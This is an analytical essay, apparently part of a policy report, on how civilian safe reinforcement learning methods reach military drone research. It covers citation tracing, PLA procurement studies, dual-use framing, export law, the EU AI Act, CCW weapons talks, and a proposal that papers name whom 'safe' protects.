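Methods can also move from military to civilian machines. Run-time assurance is the aerospace term for a back-up system that monitors a controller and takes over before the controller breaks a limit, much like the safety filters described earlier. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system does this on the F-16. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system levels the wings and pulls up. This protects the pilot, the aircraft and anyone below, and the system doesn't use RL. The rule doesn't depend on the aircraft being armed, so a similar system could protect a civilian aircraft, including one with a learned autopilot.

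Ray and colleagues also argue for constraints in RL by citing older engineering practice in system safety, including NASA's, in which making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm.

The reference lists of the two Xi'an papers show that methods also pass from one country's military research to another country's laboratories. The *MSMAR-RL* team cites a published account of an RL agent that competed in DARPA's dogfighting trials, and Yue and colleagues cite a study of swarm tactics from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Limiting the publication of civilian robotics research would not have prevented this transfer.

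### Evidence of demand in China

Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University help show whether the Chinese military wants such methods. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. In one request, the PLA specified that a system to coordinate autonomous machines should support "typical deep reinforcement learning algorithms". In another, it sought simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne systems over distances of more than 200 miles.

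The word "typical" suggests that the buyer expected to run standard algorithms rather than commission new ones. Many requests also had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA seems to have been looking for suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. A company with three months to deliver a prototype would have good reason to start from a published method.

This is weak evidence of demand for RL, and it doesn't show demand for safe RL specifically. The study quotes only one request that names RL, although it largely excludes requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, some of which might also name it. Probasco and colleagues don't identify the individual documents, partly because the documents are no longer online, so outsiders can't check the wording. They also stress that the requests don't show whether the PLA adopted anything that resulted from them.

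The earlier study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), explains why a method labelled "safe" might appeal. It reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. At least 36 came from authors at PLA institutions or in the defence industry. Many of the authors doubted that current AI was trustworthy enough for war, and some feared that it would kill civilians or attack friendly forces. They also complained that China lacked standards for testing such systems and combat data for training them, since it had not fought a war in over four decades.

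Yue and colleagues partly answer these doubts. They write that the safety of RL has to improve "before practical use", and a cost limit does make one aspect of a drone's behaviour more predictable. But it doesn't make the policy easier to explain, which was one of the main complaints. Limiting radar exposure also doesn't address the objection that AI can't tell combatants from non-combatants. A buyer worried about civilian deaths could read "safe" in the paper's abstract and get a system that doesn't address that concern.

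Bresnick warns that the Chinese defence experts who wrote the articles may not know about the PLA's latest systems and may censor themselves. Bresnick also makes no claim about their influence. The articles show that these experts discuss the risks in public, but not that their doubts led anyone to adopt safe RL.

### Cited, simulated or fielded

A weapons paper's reference list can show that the paper cites a method, but not that the military uses it. To show that researchers used the method in simulation, a paper has to describe running it. Showing that an armed force has fielded it requires evidence of the software in service.

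| Earlier work | Later work | Cited? | Used in simulation? | Fielded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with changes | No evidence |
| Ray and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Yes | The definition, but no mention of the code | No evidence |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | *MSMAR-RL* | Yes | Yes, with changes | No evidence |
| Yue and colleagues | *MSMAR-RL* | Yes | No | No evidence |

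The last row is only a citation. *MSMAR-RL* cites the strike study as related work but doesn't test that study's algorithm. One of the methods it tests also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but that method uses a different learning algorithm and comes from a different source.

Neither military paper describes a test on a real aircraft. Yue and colleagues planned to move next to a more realistic simulator, and the *MSMAR-RL* team to more complex scenarios and several drones. Both projects therefore seem to have been at an early stage when the papers were published. Their later progress is hard to judge, because an armed force that put such software into service would have few reasons to announce it. The flights of the X-62A and the Gripen E show that learned agents can control real fighters, but the public accounts don't link those agents to any of the methods in the table.

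Physical tests of safe RL are much easier to find in civilian robotics. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), for example, a real robot practised an energy-saving gait for 45 minutes without falling. Safety there still meant not damaging the robot.

### Whether the civilian work was necessary

A citation shows that researchers knew about an earlier paper and chose to credit it, but not that they needed it. There are several reasons to think the strike study could have succeeded without the earlier work it cites.

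Ha and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both cite Altman's 1999 book for the CMDP and a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas for the multiplier method, so Yue's team could have started from the same mathematics. The damping comes from a 1987 paper by John Platt and Alan Barr. The version of SAC that Ha and colleagues used already had a multiplier to keep the policy's behaviour varied, and adding a second one for safety was a fairly short step. Ray and colleagues had combined multipliers with two other RL algorithms the year before. Yue and colleagues published a paper in 2022 on attacking air defences, before they adopted the safety framework, so the weapons research did not depend on that framework.

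The idea behind *MSMAR-RL* has precedents. Thananjeyan and colleagues credit earlier work on back-up controllers, including a 2012 paper about a quadcopter that tracked a target on the ground. Their own contribution was to learn the recovery behaviour from data, without a precise model of the machine.

The robotics papers probably saved the later researchers time by supplying working combinations of known ideas and evidence that these could succeed on real machines. A reference list can't show how much time they saved. Reference lists also miss methods that researchers used without credit, and classified projects publish no reference lists. Following citations back from two military papers can't show how much weapons research relies on civilian safe RL, or how much of that civilian work ends up in weapons.

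## What the dual-use label does to publication and control

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Safe RL is dual-use in this sense, since the same algorithm limited the tilt of a walking robot and later the radar exposure of strike drones. Export officials use the term more narrowly, for goods, software and technology on an official list. A company may need a licence to send these abroad. An algorithm can therefore be dual-use in the everyday sense without any government controlling its export.

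### How the papers introduce themselves

Yue and colleagues' 2023 strike paper opens with civilian uses and appeared in a collection on robot safety. Other researchers at the same university have been more direct about military uses. *Research on UCAV Maneuvering Decision Method Based on Heuristic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the growing role of uncrewed combat aircraft in military operations and the goal of air superiority, and *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation* (2023) opens with the importance of drones in modern warfare.

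Northwestern Polytechnical University has published swarm research described in both combat and civilian terms. In *Collaborative decision-making for UAV swarm confrontation based on reinforcement learning*, Jiao, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a swarm to fight another swarm. *Hierarchical Graph-Attention Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HG-MARL, a system for civilian swarms of mixed drones.

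| Paper | Use given at the start | Task in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 2023 | Civilian work such as disaster management | Get past enemy radar and destroy a target |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Military operations | Manoeuvre in air combat |
| *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method*, 2023 | Modern warfare | Destroy the enemy and protect a base |
| Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | "Adversarial interactions" between swarms | Fight another swarm |
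| HG-MARL, 2026 | Inspection, emergency response, environmental monitoring, search and rescue | Share out tasks and avoid hazards |

Jiao and colleagues describe the fighting openly in their abstract but are vague about its purpose. They designed the reward to make the drones "more aggressive" and to meet "real-world demands", which they don't specify. The abstract doesn't contain the words "military", "weapon" or "safety", so a reader can't tell from it whether the drones are armed.

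HG-MARL uses a high-level policy to allocate resources and a low-level policy to control each drone. It represents the changing team of drones as a network, uses a memory of earlier observations and masks some actions. In three simulated scenarios it completed 92.9, 89.8 and 82.6 per cent of tasks, between 15 and 21 percentage points more than MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents together. The evaluation also included tests with degraded communications.

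HG-MARL's design resembles that of HG-STR, the strike system from the same university, but that doesn't make HG-MARL disguised weapons research. A rescue team searching a collapsed town and a swarm searching for targets both have to divide up the work and keep going when they lose contact.

In the strike paper, Yue and colleagues describe the missile, the decoy and the target plainly, and their 2022 paper names the suppression of air defences in its title, so the strike paper's opening does not prove that they intended to hide anything. Authors often begin with the broadest uses of a technology, and an introduction about safety suits a collection on robot safety. But the framing affects who finds a paper and how they describe it. *MSMAR-RL*, for example, cites the strike paper for collision avoidance.

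An ethics statement can also differ from the work it accompanies. *MSMAR-RL*, for example, is a paper on air combat but includes a civilian-use statement. Such a statement records what the authors want but doesn't bind readers.

A funding statement identifies who paid for a project but doesn't establish what the project's cost function protects. A civilian science fund can pay for work that an army later adopts, and a defence ministry can pay for a better collision alarm. Funding still matters for judging a researcher's independence. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, want universities to be more open about military money in AI research and to strengthen their ethics oversight of it.

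### Whether safer weapons are easier to field

If an army holds a weapon back because it can't trust the software, a method that makes the software more dependable removes an obstacle to using the weapon. On this view, the people who develop safety methods share responsibility for the weapons that use them. The premise has some support, since the Chinese experts in Bresnick's review named distrust of AI as an obstacle to military use, and Yue and colleagues present safer RL as a requirement for practical use.

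Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons may lead governments to start more wars, even assuming they cause no more civilian deaths than conventional weapons. The argument would therefore apply even to methods that protect civilians. Sending machines instead of soldiers reduces deaths on the attacker's side, which makes starting a war politically easier. An opponent who can't deter an invasion by killing soldiers may turn to terrorism or attacks on civilians instead.

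Suppose, with invented numbers, that better software reduces civilian deaths in a typical war from 1,000 to 600. If governments then fight two such wars instead of one, the total rises to 1,200. The effect grows as the weapons improve, so the 2024 paper concludes that better machine learning can't solve the problem.

This argument about autonomous weapons is serious, but it is hard to use as a criticism of safe RL in particular. The 2024 paper cites historical research on military dominance and offers no way to measure how many extra wars autonomous weapons would cause. The same reasoning applies to long-range missiles and anything else that keeps soldiers away from the fighting.

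Responsibility comes in degrees. If Yue and colleagues' strike study contributed to a later weapon, its contribution would be much more specific and much easier to foresee than any from Ha and colleagues' walking robot. An official who approved that weapon without asking what "safe" meant would bear more responsibility than either research team.

### What withholding the methods would change

The opposite view is that armies will build these weapons anyway, so withholding safety methods would only make the weapons harder to control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly accept the premise. They would prefer that the weapons did not exist, but think the time for discussing a complete ban is passing because the major powers have already committed to such weapons. Almost nobody would want to withhold safety methods such as the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system.

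But the argument depends on the method limiting harm to someone other than the attacker. In the strike simulation, withholding the constraint would only have left the attacking drones in radar range slightly longer, without making people near the target any worse off.

The argument is much stronger for a filter that prevents a weapon from firing near civilians, but these military papers don't provide one. Publishing such a filter would give an army a way to protect civilians but no reason to use it, and a commander who considered the filter an obstacle could leave it out.

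Researchers also have options between full publication and secrecy. They could release a general method with a worked example whose cost function counts harm to bystanders, as Tomilin and colleagues did with the neutral creatures in their video game. A weapons team could still replace that cost function, but it would have to remove the bystanders deliberately. A team that starts from Safety Gym today doesn't have to do this, because Safety Gym includes no people.

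### General algorithms and specific weapons

A third view is that control can't work because the methods are too general and their mathematics has been in textbooks for decades. Controls on hardware have also had gaps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite reports that the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target, tracks targets with a Western-built Nvidia computing module. They also cite a count of at least 24 models of such single-use attack drones in 16 countries. They advise governments to avoid "futile" restrictions on AI hardware and software.

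The optimiser is only one part of a weapon, however. Developers also need a simulator that resembles real air defences, measurements of real radars and missiles, pictures of military equipment and a connection to something that fires, all of which are harder to obtain than the optimiser. The object detector used by Lee and colleagues was less accurate on images of equipment in real use than on images like those in its training set, which suggests that good military data is valuable.

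Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend rules for explicit research on autonomous weapons and for military datasets, while leaving basic AI research and general civilian models unregulated.

Their later paper offers a test for which military systems need extra oversight. In Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a system qualifies if it meets two criteria:

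- It needs machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
- Its AI contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with or without human oversight.

Ha and colleagues' walking robot and HG-MARL, as its paper describes it, both fail the second criterion. Lee and colleagues' fire-support software would meet both criteria if an army adopted it, because the test counts giving advice. Yue and colleagues' policy would also meet both if it ran on a real armed drone. Fu and Yang's unarmed reconnaissance drone is a borderline case that depends on whether someone uses its AI to choose targets. The test does not depend on how a paper's introduction describes the work, so a team could not avoid oversight by writing about disaster relief.

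The two papers warn as much about excessive control as about weapons. The gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and officials who are unsure which advances matter may restrict too many of them. The 2024 paper predicts more export restrictions, redacted publications and research split into secret compartments. The 2025 paper adds publication bans and limits on researchers' travel to this list, and gives the example of a university laboratory coming under military classification rules.

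Governments already restrict exports of AI hardware, and the 2025 paper predicts similar controls on software and algorithms. Most of its authors are AI researchers with a professional interest in open publication, though one works at the US Army War College. All want researchers to help write the rules.

A difficulty with their proposal is that strict rules applied only to explicit weapons research might push some of it into classified laboratories, where outsiders couldn't read the cost functions. Outsiders can criticize the strike study because it was published. Rules on testing and fielding would carry less of this risk than rules on publication.

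### A comparison with censorship

In a parallel debate about chatbots, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment methods, which make AI models follow human intentions and values, are dual-use. The paper won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

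The methods work for whatever values their users choose. A company can train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and a government can have it trained the same way to refuse questions about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

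Safe RL is like alignment in that one person supplies the method and another decides what it should prevent. But the evidence of misuse is stronger for alignment. Ball and Hackemann can point to chatbots that the public already uses, whereas the strike and pursuit papers apply civilian methods only in simulations.

Misuse is also easier to define for censorship than for military use. Ball and Hackemann count alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users. A strike may be lawful, so a military application of safe RL isn't automatically misuse. Even a lawful programme can go wrong if officials believe "safe" covers civilians when it covers only the drones.

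Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They recommend competition between models, better auditing, public education and more thought by researchers about how others might use their work. Competition lets a chatbot user switch to another model, but a larger choice of weapons doesn't help the people under attack. Auditing is easier to apply to weapons, because an independent tester could check what a policy's cost function includes and add bystanders to the simulation.

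### Export law and the EU AI Act

Export controls place few limits on published research. The US Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items, generally exclude published information. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. The stricter US arms-export rules exclude public-domain information too, but under them an American engineer who helps a foreign army design a weapon may need a licence even if all the advice comes from published papers.

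The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation exempts basic scientific research and any technology already in the public domain. It defines basic research as work that isn't mainly aimed at a specific practical goal, so a paper about striking a defended target would be hard to exempt on that ground. The public-domain exemption would cover the paper after publication, but may not cover the act of publishing it. In 2012, under an earlier version of the EU rules, the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing experiments on bird flu.

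That case involved a listed pathogen. The EU list describes drones by physical properties, such as how long they can fly, which a general RL algorithm doesn't have. Many of the strike and swarm papers also come from universities in Xi'an, where Chinese law, rather than American or European law, governs what researchers publish about their work.

The EU AI Act applies even less to this research. Article 2, as adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It separately excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product goes on the market. Yue and colleagues' simulated strike would be outside the Act for both reasons, even if they had run the simulation in Europe.

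A company that sold an inspection swarm in the EU could not rely on either exclusion. The Act might therefore impose duties on the maker of a drone that inspects power lines but not on the maker of one built only to attack them. The military exclusion reflects the EU's limited powers over national security and the separate law of war, not a judgment by legislators that military AI is less dangerous.

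### Conference and journal policies

Conferences can be stricter than governments because they can reject a paper. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, rules out research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' work on air combat might well fall under that rule. Yue and colleagues could reply that their primary goal is safety, and they would be right by their own definition. To object, a reviewer would have to notice that the constraint protects the attacking drones and that the reward is for completing the strike.

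Some recent papers in *Drones*, the journal that published HG-MARL, include a statement on "dual-use research of concern", a term from biology. The statements, which are often nearly identical, say that the work poses no threat to public health or national security and that the authors have taken precautions against misuse. They don't identify who would be hurt if the precautions failed.

ICML has asked authors to state the wider impact of their work, but has also offered a standard sentence for those who think nothing needs highlighting. That sentence is reasonable for a theorem about convergence rates, but in a paper about an armed drone it would let the authors comply without giving readers any information.

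### The weapons convention after November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature". SIPRI explains that this phrase left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.

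Under the group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states must take its prohibitions and requirements into account when they design and develop weapons. They should also review the legality of autonomous weapons during "study, development, acquisition, or adoption", test them in realistic simulations and reduce unintended bias, including in datasets. These provisions could affect a university with a weapons contract through the state that commissioned the work, but they don't regulate what a researcher may publish.

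The draft covers a weapon combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September 2026, the chair explained that the final wording depends on what a system can do, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on what a system was designed for. The draft would therefore cover an inspection drone that someone had armed and programmed to choose its own targets, even if its inventors had written about using it for rescue work. An algorithm published in a journal has no weapon attached, so the draft would not cover it.

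At the same meeting, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and development, or require states to share source code or training data. This is only one country's reading, but decisions require consensus, so any single country can block a stronger rule.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. The passage on legal reviews remained in the report, since Turkey's statement refers to it as paragraph 37.

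The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports the softer wording and the lack of a binding commitment.

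The decision extends the diplomatic talks by two years and places no new duties on laboratories. Even a binding treaty like the December draft would have applied only to weapons and the states that develop them, so researchers could still have called a strike simulation safe without explaining for whom.

### Naming the protected party

Journals and conferences could fix that much without a treaty. They could require every paper that uses "safe" or "safety" for a trained policy to name the protected party and list the main harms that the model leaves out. For the strike study, two sentences would be enough:

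Safety here means limiting the time the attacking drones spend within range of three radar sites. The model includes no civilians and no possibility of misidentifying the target, and it does not count exposure to the missile battery.

The best place for this statement is the abstract, because many readers see nothing else and databases distribute abstracts separately. The statement would resolve the ambiguity of *anquan* in translation and help later authors cite the study accurately. A procurement official worried about civilian deaths would learn at once that the method doesn't address them.

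Reviewers, or anyone else with the paper, could also compare a named protected party with the cost function, whereas nobody can verify a promise that a method will serve only civilian purposes. This fits the principle in Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) that oversight should depend on how a system behaves rather than what its makers intend.

The list of omitted harms is harder to get right, because authors tend to list only the harms they have thought of. A journal could instead name a few fixed groups, such as people near the target, people the system might mistake for enemies, friendly forces and people under the flight path, and ask authors to mark harm to each as modelled, left out or irrelevant. For Ha and colleagues' robot on its mattress, most of the answers would be "irrelevant", so the form would take about a minute to complete.

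Papers might all adopt the same standard wording. If every paper reported that it protected "the system and its environment", the requirement would achieve as little as the statements in *Drones*. Editors would have to reject such answers, and some journals might be reluctant to do so for fear of annoying their authors.

Disclosure would not stop anyone from building a weapon. Classified projects publish no abstracts, and a team that adopted a published method could change the cost function the next day. An accurate statement might also help a buyer looking for drones that evade radar. Admitting that a paper left out civilians would not make its method any more protective of them, and adding them to the simulator would take far more work than writing a two-sentence disclosure.
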